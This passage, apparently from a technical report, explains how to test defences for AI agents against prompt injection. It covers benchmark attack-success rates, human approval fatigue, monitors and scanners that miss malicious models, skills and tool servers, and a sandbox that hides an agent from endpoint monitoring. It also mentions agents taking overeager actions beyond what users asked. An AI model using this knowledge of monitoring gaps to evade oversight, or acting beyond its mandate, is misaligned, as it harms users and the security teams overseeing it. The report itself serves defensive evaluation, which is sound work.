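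AgentDojo may make such designs look better than they are, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require this. The tasks also include helpful instructions in outside text, such as a message on a checkout page telling the shopper to log in first. CaMeL stopped every attack, but this is little evidence of security because it also completed none of the tasks with any of the four models tested.

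With three commercial models, undefended agents completed 52–60% of the AgentDyn tasks, and those using Progent completed 7–25%. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and eventually blocked almost all the useful ones. Agents using a third design, DRIFT, completed 30–37%. Three of the AgentDyn researchers also designed DRIFT, so someone else should confirm that ranking. The researchers also told agents to finish without asking users for confirmation, whereas a real product might ask when its plan no longer fits.

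AgentDyn measures lost work better than it measures security, because it used one well-known attack template by default and, as Li and colleagues admit, its attacks are weak against the newest models.

Neither benchmark predicts what the shop would lose by using the gate. Fixed rules suit most refunds, which follow the same few steps, but may not suit requests from customers who write about two orders at once or about an order placed under another name. The shop can replay a month of genuine requests in a test system, once with the gate on and once with it off, and have staff examine each refund that went through only with it off. They should record refunds that wait for approval separately from those the gate refuses, because a day's delay is a smaller loss than no refund.

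### Testing human approval

The shop's new rule relies on staff to catch fraudulent refunds to new accounts, so their approval is a control that also needs testing. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as they saw more. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the figure at 97%. Careful reviewers would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention, a tester has to include requests that reviewers should refuse.

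Anthropic compared how well human testers and auto mode block dangerous commands. According to Hyrax's summary, the testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than the many small requests that follow it.

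The shop can test its reviewers with decoys, harmless requests that look like fraud. A decoy might ask for a refund to an account that isn't in the customer's name. The account belongs to the shop, and the payment system cancels the transfer if a reviewer approves it, so the shop loses no money. The shop should spread decoys over the working day and compare early requests with late ones. It should also count the genuine refunds that reviewers refuse.

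Decoys have to be rare and look ordinary. If one request in five is a decoy, staff will expect fraud and look harder than they normally would. If every decoy has an obvious flaw, the test only measures whether staff notice that flaw. Human testers can write some of the decoys and revise them after seeing which ones staff approved. The shop should tell staff that it uses decoys, and use the results to improve the approval screen or reduce the workload before it blames anyone. For example, the screen could show the customer's name next to the name on the new account.

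Asking for approval less often should also help. Anthropic's sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside it. The shop's gate similarly allows refunds to the original card without review.

Auto mode goes further and lets a model decide about most actions in the user's place. Anthropic says it catches about 83% of overeager behaviour, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises the evaluation, reports that this figure comes from only 52 examples, so auto mode missed about nine. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Some risky file edits never reached the model, so auto mode fails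 the first requirement for a reference monitor. The two tests used very different cases, so neither rate measures auto mode's general performance. Like a guardrail, auto mode needs adaptive testing because a model makes the decision.

### Do fixed rules resist adaptive attackers better than detectors?

The main argument for fixed rules is that attackers can't change them by rewording an email, which can be enough to fool a detector. Shkolnikov's design has both kinds of defence. He proves that untrusted text can't authorise an action, assuming that the operator labels each source correctly and that nobody has compromised the monitor. He can only measure how well the system's answers resist injected instructions, and they did so 87% of the time under adaptive attack.

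Experiments also suggest that action controls withstand adaptive attacks better than text detectors do. Adaptive attacks never succeeded against the fixed policies in *Only What You've Signed up For*, and in tests by Progent's designers, three kinds of adaptive attack raised the attack success rate only slightly. *AgentSys* (2026), another design that isolates untrusted text, also reports limited success for attacks that a program revised repeatedly. In most scenarios, by contrast, adaptive attacks got past the text detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. But designers ran nearly all the tests of action controls themselves, and no one has yet tested both kinds of defence against the same strong attacker.

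A bigger problem is that many of these tests give the attacker a goal that requires a forbidden action, such as sending money to an unknown account when the user has asked only for a summary. Fixed rules should do well on such tests. *Only What You've Signed up For* acknowledges that an attacker could still steer the agent among the permitted actions. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, and they removed two AgentDojo goals in which the attacker persuades the agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel's information could simply change it. That may be true of hotels, but in other settings a permitted action can do serious harm, as the Cowork case showed.

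The missing experiment would give a strong attacker the full rules and set only goals that can be achieved through permitted actions. It would use a capable model, score attacks by the harm done, and include a run without defences. The same attacker would also get the same budget to attack a guardrail, for comparison. Narisetty and colleagues say their next study will cover attacks confined to authorised actions. They also haven't tried attacks that use the model's internal parameters.

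Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that fixed rules can reliably stop the actions they forbid, provided that every route to those actions passes through the rules and no model can loosen them. At the shop, if an email persuades the agent to propose a refund to a new account, the request still goes to a member of staff for review. An attacker with 500 attempts would therefore start trying to persuade the reviewer, and a test that replaced the reviewer with automatic approval or refusal would miss this.

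## Testing posture tools

The shop's refund gate protects money only while its settings stay as they were when tested. If a developer gives the helpdesk agent an account that can edit the gate's rules, or connects a tool that nobody has reviewed, the earlier results no longer apply. A posture tool should report such changes, and the tester can check this by creating an unsafe setting.

### How a posture tool works

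Tenable's *AI security posture management (AI-SPM)*, a vendor's guide, describes a six-phase cycle. The tool connects to the organisation's cloud accounts and lists the models, agents, AI services and training data there. It labels the sensitive data, works out which people and programs can reach each item, and compares the settings with a set of rules. It then ranks the problems and suggests fixes. Some products also read activity logs or, like Microsoft's, source code.

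The ranking depends on how problems combine. A model that anyone on the internet can query may be harmless on its own, and so may a program with more permissions than it needs. But if the program can reach the model and the model was trained on customer records, an attacker may be able to get from the internet to the records. Vendors call such a route an attack path and rank the problems along it higher than they would rank each one alone.

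All of this depends on the inventory, because a tool can't check an agent it hasn't found. Microsoft calls discovery arguably the principal role of AI-SPM. Since Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about what its tool covers, a customer should create a harmless agent in each service it uses and check which ones appear in the inventory.

### Five failures to test for

- **The tool never finds the asset.** Agents often get their tools from tool servers, programs that commonly use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). To find such servers on the internet, *Exposed by Design* (2026) needed eleven sources, including certificate records, code-sharing sites and internet-wide scans. A posture tool that reads only connected cloud accounts would miss a server that an employee runs elsewhere.
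- **The tool lists the asset but doesn't recognise the fault.** In a small laboratory test, *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) used a program that reads servers' code without running it. It detected both of the unsafe servers written in Python and none of the seven written in JavaScript. Running the servers exposed all nine.
- **The tool ranks the finding too low.** A report in 400th place is little use to staff who read the top fifty.
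- **The finding comes too late.** Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe a malicious model on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It gave an outsider control of any computer that loaded it. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days before Ali and Case's scanner flagged it, and none of the site's own scanners had done so.
- **The tool reports a setting as safe when it isn't.** For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), researchers uploaded harmful test files to Hugging Face in a format that none of its scanners supported. The site labelled them "Safe".

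The last failure can do more damage than having no tool, because staff may stop looking for problems. So a tester should check that the tool distinguishes "no problem found" from "not checked".

### Planting faults

To measure these failures, the tester plants known faults, keeps a private list of them, and compares the list with what the tool reports.

**Planted faults should come from real attack paths.** The tester starts with a harm and works backwards to a fault that could allow it. For example, a thief could redirect the shop's refunds with an account that can edit the gate's rules, and might get into that account with an access key left in source code, so the tester plants a key there. Published failures suggest other faults. Anthropic had test environments that it wrongly believed were offline, so the tester can plant an environment labelled "offline" that has a working connection.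 Some faults should match the tool's published rules and others should not, because if they all matched, the test would show only whether the existing rules work.

A fault planted to test a posture tool must not help a real attacker, so the tester uses invented customer records, keys that grant no access and services that return an empty page. The tester sets each fault to delete itself on a fixed date. A senior manager approves the plan and keeps a copy of the list of faults.

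Planting faults in safe places can distort their ranking, however. Tenable says its tool scores a model in a test area with synthetic data below one in live use that exposes private data. If the tester plants every fault in a test account, the tool's low rankings may be correct. Some faults therefore belong in live accounts, next to realistic invented records, with no connection to anything valuable.

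Neither the staff who run the tool nor its vendor should know which faults the tester has planted. To keep the faults hidden, the tester creates the faulty assets through the normal deployment process, gives them ordinary names, and spreads the work over several weeks. For each faulty asset, the tester also creates one that is identical except that it has the safe setting. If the tool flags both, it hasn't detected the fault. A manager holds the list of planted faults and can step in if staff begin an emergency response.

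For each fault, the tester records when it went live, when the asset appeared in the inventory, when the tool reported the fault, how high the finding ranked, and when someone repaired it. The tester then tries the attack path again, because staff can close a ticket without removing the fault.

Suppose the shop plants five examples of each of eight faults, and the tool reports 34 of the 40.

| Planted fault | Reported (of 5) |
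|---|---|
| AI service open to the internet | 5 |
| Access key in source code | 5 |
| Agent account with excessive permissions | 5 |
| Software library with a known vulnerability | 5 |
| Logging switched off | 5 |
| Unreviewed tool server connected to an agent | 4 |
| Network filter that is on but allows every address | 3 |
| Agent in a cloud account that nobody registered | 2 |

The tool caught 85% of the forty faults overall, but forty is too few to make that rate precise. The misses have different causes. Three agents never entered the inventory, so the shop has to connect more accounts. The tool listed one tool server but had no rule that applied to it. It marked two network filters as healthy because it checked only that they were on.

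Staff also have to act on the tool's reports before any fault is repaired. Suppose 30 of the 34 findings appeared within the shop's one-day limit, and 21 of those ranked high enough for staff to read. Staff marked 18 as repaired, but two of those attack paths still worked when the tester retried them. Only 16 of the 40 faults therefore led to a prompt report and a working repair. The other 24 left the shop exposed, though the tool's vendor isn't responsible for all of them.

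Attackers can look for whatever a tool misses, so the tester should too. After the first round, the tester plants variations on the faults the tool missed or barely caught. The tester can also take a fault the tool reported in one cloud service and plant it in another service, or in a server written in a different programming language.

### Estimating how many agents nobody has found

Planting faults tests how the tool handles assets the tester created, but it doesn't measure how many agents the shop's staff have built without telling anyone. Ecologists have a similar problem counting animals, which they solve by comparing two catches.

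Suppose one posture tool finds 60 agents at the shop, another finds 50, and 40 agents appear on both lists. The first tool found 40 of the second tool's 50 agents, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the agents, its 60 must be 80% of the total, which makes the total 75:

60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The tools have found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different agents between them, so the estimate leaves five that neither has found.

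Medical researchers use the same method to count cases of disease that are missing from official records. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version that adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which also gives about 75 here. Its formula for random error puts the range at roughly 70 to 81 agents. The study lists four conditions for the method:

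- The population must be clearly defined and must not change during the count.
- The researcher must be able to match cases reliably between the two lists.
- The lists must be independent.
- Every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list.

Posture tools are likely to violate the last two conditions. Suppose the shop actually has 100 agents. Half are in well-organised accounts, where each tool finds 90% of them, and half are elsewhere, where each finds only 30%. Each tool finds 60 agents (45 + 15), and about 45 appear on both lists. The estimate is 60 × 60 / 45 = 80, which is 20 too low. The agents that are easy for one tool to find are also easy for the other, so the lists overlap heavily and make both tools look more thorough than they are.

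Agents that neither tool can find don't affect the estimate. If staff run 25 agents on personal accounts that neither tool can read, the counts remain 60, 50 and 40, and the estimate is still 75. The formula for random error doesn't account for this undercount either.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that researchers can't test the assumptions directly with only two lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. A useful third list for the shop would come from a different kind of record, such as invoices from model providers. If the estimate of 75 agents is right, the two tools have found 93% of them, so if the invoices show 20 agents, the tools should have found about 19 of those. If they have found only 12, many more agents are missing than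 the estimate suggests.

The estimate can also be too high. If one tool covers mainly Microsoft's cloud and the other mainly Amazon's, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will produce a huge number. The same happens if the tools give one agent two different names and the tester fails to match them. The tester should compare the tools on services they both cover, run them on the same day, and confirm that each listed item is an agent.

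### Checks that a feature is switched on

*Verification & Testing* is an April 2026 test plan for Microsoft Defender's AI posture feature, aimed at US financial firms. It appears on a personal GitHub site, not one of Microsoft's. Most of its twelve tests check that the feature is running, not that it would catch an unsafe setting.

| What the plan checks | Number of checks | What could still be wrong |
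|---|---|---|
| A feature is on or a data connection is healthy | 4 | The feature catches nothing |
| A list, warning or risk score appears | 4 | Most of the important entries are missing |
| The inventory matches the firm's own records | 2 | Some assets are missing from both |
| Open findings have an owner and a due date | 1 | The tool never reported some faults |
| A test attack produces an alert | 1 | The tool misses unsafe settings |

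For the test attack, staff type a well-known jailbreak prompt into an agent that is not in live use, then look for an alert within about five minutes. This tests whether Defender detects an attack while an agent is running. None of the twelve checks involves planting an unsafe setting, although the product's posture feature is designed to find such settings.

The check on attack paths is especially weak. The plan allows a result of zero paths if the firm documents a reason, such as all its AI services being private. Staff who rely on the tool's inventory could give that reason even if the tool has missed a public service. Planting a public service with invented data would expose the mistake.

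The simpler checks are still worth running, and comparing the inventory with the firm's own records can reveal missing assets. According to the plan, its procedures alone don't establish that the control is effective. A firm could keep all twelve checks and add a few planted faults.

### Endpoint monitoring and Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork's virtual machine kept out endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches a computer's running programs for signs of an attack and alerts a security team. Security teams at companies evaluating the product asked Anthropic why this software couldn't monitor the agent.

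The EDR software ran outside the virtual machine and could detect only the process running the virtual machine. It couldn't inspect the files and programs inside. Anthropic lists this among the risks it missed, even though the isolation was working as intended.

A posture tool could correctly report that the laptop's EDR software is installed and running even though nothing is monitoring the agent's commands in the virtual machine. To test for this gap, the tester performs a harmless action that the EDR software is known to flag, once directly on the laptop and once inside the virtual machine. If only the action on the laptop triggers an alert, the monitoring works but the virtual machine's isolation blocks it.

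For now, Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. The tester should measure how long an event takes to reach the security team this way. If a malicious tool result leads an agent to send data out through an approved service, Anthropic says the log shows only a successful, authorised request, so the security team would find nothing suspicious even in a complete log.

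### Scanners of model files

Tenable's and Microsoft's descriptions of their posture products give no measured detection rates, and independent tests of whole products are hard to find, so any rate a salesperson quotes is probably the vendor's own figure. The published measurements cover the narrower task of scanning components for malicious content before anyone uses them. Many come from researchers who were also presenting a rival scanner.

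Model files are the best-studied components. Many models come in a format called pickle, which can run code when someone loads the file. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined about 10,000 popular collections on Hugging Face and found 9,544 pickle-based models. The site had no valid scan result for 685 of them, or about 7%.

Ali and Case compared four existing scanners with their own, ModelShield, which runs each model and monitors what it does. They tested the scanners on a public collection of 84 malicious and 252 benign files. They also scanned 145,000 recent uploads to three sites. ModelShield found 41 malicious models among these uploads, and Ali and Case checked how many of the 41 the other scanners caught.

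| Scanner | Malicious files caught (of 84) | False alarms (of 252) | Recent malicious models caught (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

PickleScan caught 94% of the older collection but only 56% of the recent models, so a good score on known files didn't predict a good score on newer ones. ModelShield's perfect score in the last column doesn't show that it works well, because the 41 models are the ones it found. A fairer check used 10,000 of the uploads. The four other scanners flagged 565 files, and a manual review confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of those eight. The other 557 flags were false alarms, about 70 for every malicious model.

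ModelShield missed 37 files in the older collection. Of these, 23 ran but did only something harmless, such as printing a message, so whether the scanner should have flagged them depends on the definition of malicious. Nine others needed software or an operating system that the test computer didn't have, though a real victim might have had it.

Ali and Case also tried 29 published ways of disguising a malicious file. The existing scanners caught between 9 and 19 of them, and ModelShield caught all 29. The test was static, and attackers can practise on the existing scanners in private, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

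Qin and colleagues tested three of the same scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. ModelScan failed to analyse about a fifth of the files. Its reported miss rate of 8.4% excludes those files, and counting the malicious ones among them as missed would raise the rate to about 17%. PickleScan missed none of the malicious files it managed to scan but wrongly flagged 28.7% of the benign ones. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, missed no malicious files and had a false alarm rate of 0.7%, on a benchmark they built themselves.

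The two studies report very different detection rates for Fickling. Ali and Case report that it caught 2 of 84 malicious files, whereas Qin and colleagues report that it missed only 1.2%, even though they built their benchmark partly from the same collection. The teams may have used different versions of Fickling or interpreted its error messages differently. Both found that it flagged nearly every benign file, so it would be of little use whichever detection rate is right. A tester should decide before the test whether a crash counts as a detection, a miss or neither.

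### Scanners of agent skills

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a new task. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a public registry of skills called ClawHub, which displays the verdicts of three scanners. One uses a language model, one searches the text and code for suspicious patterns, and the third is VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs.

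*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the three scanners often disagreed. Of the 61,990 skills they had all checked, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports similar disagreement, with 81.9% of flagged skills flagged by only one scanner.

The two-tool estimate is unsuitable for these flags because the scanners look for different things and many of the flags are false alarms. With so little overlap, it would suggest an enormous number of undiscovered malicious skills.

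Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience label 180 skills, without seeing the scanners' results, to find out which verdicts were right. The language-model scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern scanner 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. This is some of the better evidence on scanners, since Xiong and Zhang weren't promoting one of their own. But the rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files they could verify, not to the whole registry, and the reviewers flagged any skill that deserved a closer look, not just malicious ones.

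*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on 839 malicious and 545 benign skills with more reliable labels. Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the benign ones. SkillSpector caught none and wrongly flagged 0.55%. SkillFortify caught 25.3% but wrongly flagged 49.9%, so it was about twice as likely to flag a benign skill as a malicious one.

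These low rates partly reflect the test settings. Wang and colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction file, without its scripts, and ran SkillSpector with its language model turned off. On ClawHub, with the language model on, SkillSpector raised warnings about 75.3% of the skills that the registry's final verdict called suspicious. This shows how much one setting can change a product's behaviour, though it isn't an independent measure of accuracy.

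Wang and colleagues also trained simple text classifiers. When training and test skills came from the same sources, the best classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills. On skills from new sources, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. It had apparently learned to treat an unfamiliar style as a sign of malice. An organisation should therefore include its own staff's skills among the clean twins in a planted-fault test.

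Studies of the same registry can also produce very different flag rates. *Context Matters* (2026) found that VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of ClawHub's skills, while *ClawHub Security Signals* reported 7.75%. The studies appeared three months apart and may have counted doubtful verdicts differently. Neither percentage measures how many skills are malicious.

### Scanners of tool servers

The evidence on tool servers is thinner, and most of it comes from designers of competing tools. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP server scanner on tampered servers. The scanner caught 15.9% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 16.3%, which is about as good as flagging servers at random. The researchers ran it as a local text search, without its optional language model.

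The scanner read only the list of tools that each server advertises, and an attacker can change what a tool does without changing its description. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which looks for accidental vulnerabilities, gives a similar reason for another scanner's misses. Many of the flaws were in the code that handles a tool's inputs, which a scanner can't check by reading descriptions.

*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) used a form of the planted-fault method. The researchers wrote a program that assembled malicious servers from a small set of parts, then ran two open-source scanners on them. Both had limited success. A tester can generate many servers this way, but because they share the same few parts, testing a hundred may reveal little more than testing ten.

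For its own test, the shop could plant a server with an accurate description but a harmless fault in its code, such as writing an unnecessary marker file. It should also plant a server that works properly for a week and then changes. Anthropic warns that a tool running on someone else's computer can change at any time after a customer approves it. A scanner that checks each server only once, before approval, would pass the second server and miss the change.

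## Reading the results

A test produces a count, such as 34 of 40 planted faults reported, or no misdirected refunds in 60 scenarios. The conclusions a count supports depend on how many attempts the attacker had, how many scenarios the tester tried, and how rare attacks are among ordinary emails. Basic probability is enough to work this out.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. If a control lets through 5% of attempts, about 40% of attackers who try ten times would succeed, as would more than 99% of those who try a hundred times.

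The table compares this formula with published results on two of Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmarks, Agent Red Teaming (ART) and Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI). GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model.

| Model | Benchmark | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
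| Claude Opus 4.7 | ART | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The Opus 4.5 figures appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark. Narisetty and colleagues give the same figures but say they come from coding tests, which seems to be a mistake. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 (the report a developer publishes about a model's testing) gives much lower rates for coding, 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200 in extended thinking mode. The card reports results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts only for ART.

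The card has two ART charts. One covers indirect injections, and the other adds direct injections and jailbreaks, which succeeded more often. The Decoder doesn't say which chart it used, so the drop from 4.7% for Opus 4.5 to 0.1% for Opus 4.7 may come partly from comparing different sets of attacks.

Attacks described as adaptive may not have been adapted to the model being tested. Anthropic describes the hundred attempts on Opus 4.7 as adaptive, but according to the Opus 4.5 card, ART consists of attacks that experts had already refined in a competition and that worked on several models. An attacker who revised them against Opus 4.7 would probably do better.

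### Scenarios of unequal difficulty

Every reported rate in the table is lower than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.7, this may be only rounding, since "roughly 0.1%" could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would put the prediction anywhere from 5% to 14%. Rounding can't explain the gap for Opus 4.5, where the formula predicts near-certain success after a hundred attempts but attackers succeeded 63% of the time.

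The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose attackers can never succeed in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The average success rate is then 4.7% at one attempt, 34.1% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred, almost exactly the published figures. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't show that 37% of the scenarios were impossible. But in any such mixture, putting the average into the formula overestimates success over repeated attempts, because later attempts are wasted on scenarios where the attacker has already succeeded or never could.

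Two tests can have nearly the same success rate per attempt even though the attacker succeeds in very different shares of the scenarios. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives both rates for Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that made 200 attempts in each scenario. In 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800, all in one scenario. If every attempt had had the same chance, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about 66% of the scenarios, but it did so in only 7%. In coding, nearly the same share of attempts succeeded (0.56%), but the successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios.

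A high success rate for single attempts can also hide scenarios in which the attack never succeeds. VentureBeat reports that single attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in a similar computer-use test. After 200 attempts the rate was 78.6%, which matches 11 of 14 scenarios, so all 200 attempts apparently failed in each of the other three.

Learning has the opposite effect. The formula assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first, which isn't true of an adaptive attacker. In the test by Deep and colleagues, 380 attacks on the input screening failed to extract all the secrets, and then the next ten succeeded. An estimate of p based on the first 380 would have been zero. The shop's claim allows 500 attempts, so its testers have to make all 500 rather than extrapolate from 50.

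### What a small test can rule out

If the attacker wins none of n scenarios, the true rate may still be above zero. The usual method is to ask how high the rate could be before a clean result became a surprise, where "a surprise" means something that would happen less than 5% of the time. A clean result has probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

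p = 3 / n

The shop claims that an attacker can misdirect a refund in fewer than 5% of scenarios. To bring the 95% upper bound down to 5%, it needs about 60 scenarios in which the attacker never succeeds (59, by the exact formula). At 500 attempts each, that is 30,000 emails. If the attacker succeeds in one scenario, the claim isn't refuted, but the shop would need 93 scenarios in total to support it at the same confidence, or 124 if the attacker succeeds in two. The shop should choose the number of scenarios before it starts, because adding more until the result looks good enough would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

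The browser test in the Opus 5 system card shows how easily people read too much into a result of zero successful attacks. Professional attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded with Anthropic's auto mode switched on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from this result. By the rule above, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% of scenarios. This bound counts the 129 scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts, which would give 0.23%, because ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent. It also applies only to browser scenarios, so it doesn't cover Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode in a different product, Claude Code.

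Smaller tests rule out even less. The Opus 4.5 card calls the computer-use test "fully saturated" for that model in extended thinking mode, because no attack succeeded. But with only 14 scenarios, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 19%. Against the next model, Opus 4.6, attacks apparently succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios. Anthropic had promised stronger attacks, so the difference may be due as much to the attacks as to the model.

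When a result is neither zero nor perfect, the tester can calculate a range of plausible rates. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If x is the observed rate and n the sample size, its 95% limits are

(x + 1.92/n ± 1.96 √(x(1 − x)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

For the posture tool that reported 34 of 40 planted faults, x is 0.85 and the interval runs from 71% to 93%. A rival that caught 30 of 40 would have an interval of 60% to 86%, so the test couldn't confidently tell the two products apart. Even these ranges are too narrow if the buyer cares about new kinds of fault. The forty faults were five copies each of eight kinds, and a tool that has a rule for one copy usually catches all five. The effective sample size for estimating what share of kinds the tool catches is therefore closer to eight than to forty.

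The same caution applies to rankings of models. In the coding test without extra safeguards, Opus 5 lost 13 of 40 scenarios with extended thinking, Mythos 5 lost 8 and Sonnet 5 lost 7. The intervals for Opus 5 (20–48%) and Mythos 5 (10–35%) overlap heavily. Since all the models faced the same 40 scenarios, a better comparison would count the scenarios that one model lost and another survived, but the card doesn't include those counts. Anthropic warns that it marks the best scores without considering the margin of error.

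### Why real attackers may beat the bound

All these bounds assume the tested scenarios are a random sample of the ones attackers will try, but attackers look for the weakest scenario and then return to it.

In the Opus 5 computer-use test, an attacker who picked a scenario at random and made ten attempts would have had about a 4% chance of success. About 15 of 200 attempts succeeded in the one weak scenario, so an attacker who already knew about it would have had a 54% chance of success in ten attempts.

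A test in which no attack succeeds can also miss the weak scenarios. If attackers can win in 3% of the scenarios at the shop, a random sample of 60 has a 16% chance of containing none of them. The thief needs only one weak scenario, and can sell it to others. Testing more scenarios would lower the bound, but wouldn't help if the testers all think alike or never try the attachments. The bound also applies only to attackers as skilled as the testers.

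In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, whereas real attackers don't know the target's setup and risk detection each time they fail. That is a fair argument about the chance that a particular attacker harms a particular customer. It is less reassuring for the coding test, because Anthropic attacked Opus 5 with a version of Shade trained only against earlier models.

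To account for attackers' choices, a tester can divide the scenarios into two groups. The first is a random sample of what the agent does, and the bound applies to it. The second contains the scenarios where the control looks weakest, and the tester reports each of those results separately, without averaging them.

### Few attacks among many emails

Suppose 200,000 emails reach the shop, of which 20 are attacks. The guardrail detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine emails.

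| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attacks | 19 | 1 |
| 199,980 genuine emails | about 1,000 | about 198,980 |

Fewer than 2% of the alerts are real attacks. The shop gets about ten false alarms a day, and a real alert would turn up about every five days. Staff who see fifty false alerts for each real one will probably start to close them without reading them, much as Claude Code's users came to approve nearly every prompt.

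Better detection hardly changes this, because a guardrail that caught all 20 attacks would add only one true alert. To make half the alerts true, the shop would have to cut false alarms about fiftyfold, to roughly 0.01% of genuine emails. When attacks are rare, the false alarm rate matters more than the detection rate for the people reading the alerts.

Vendors' own test sets can hide the problem because attacks often make up a far larger share of them than of real traffic. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in a Bangladeshi newspaper, reports figures for a monitor Anthropic uses to look for misuse of Claude. After each answer, Claude reviews the conversation and flags it for people to read if it looks suspicious. In tests, the monitor caught 78% of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones. About 99% of its flags would be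 correct on a test set that was half harmful, but fewer than 1% would be correct if one real conversation in 10,000 were harmful (an assumed rate, since the article gives none). The same arithmetic applies to prompt injection filters.

Such a monitor can still be useful. Anthropic's monitor also estimates how urgent each case is, and it caught 94% of the high-priority ones, so reviewers can begin with those. A false flag takes a reviewer a few minutes to check. But when a guardrail wrongly blocks an email, a customer goes without an answer, so the shop can tolerate far fewer false alarms from it.

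Operators can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks in its cyber safeguards while it works to reduce false alarms. It also reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic has since released newer models, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

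### Two controls in a row

As with the shop's guardrail and gate, two controls that each miss 10% of attacks miss 1% together only if their misses are independent, and up to 10% otherwise. The general rule is

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of *those* missed by the second

If two controls each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, the pair misses 1%. If the second control instead misses half of the attacks that get past the first, the pair misses 5%. The pair can also miss less than 1% when each control tends to catch the attacks that the other misses.

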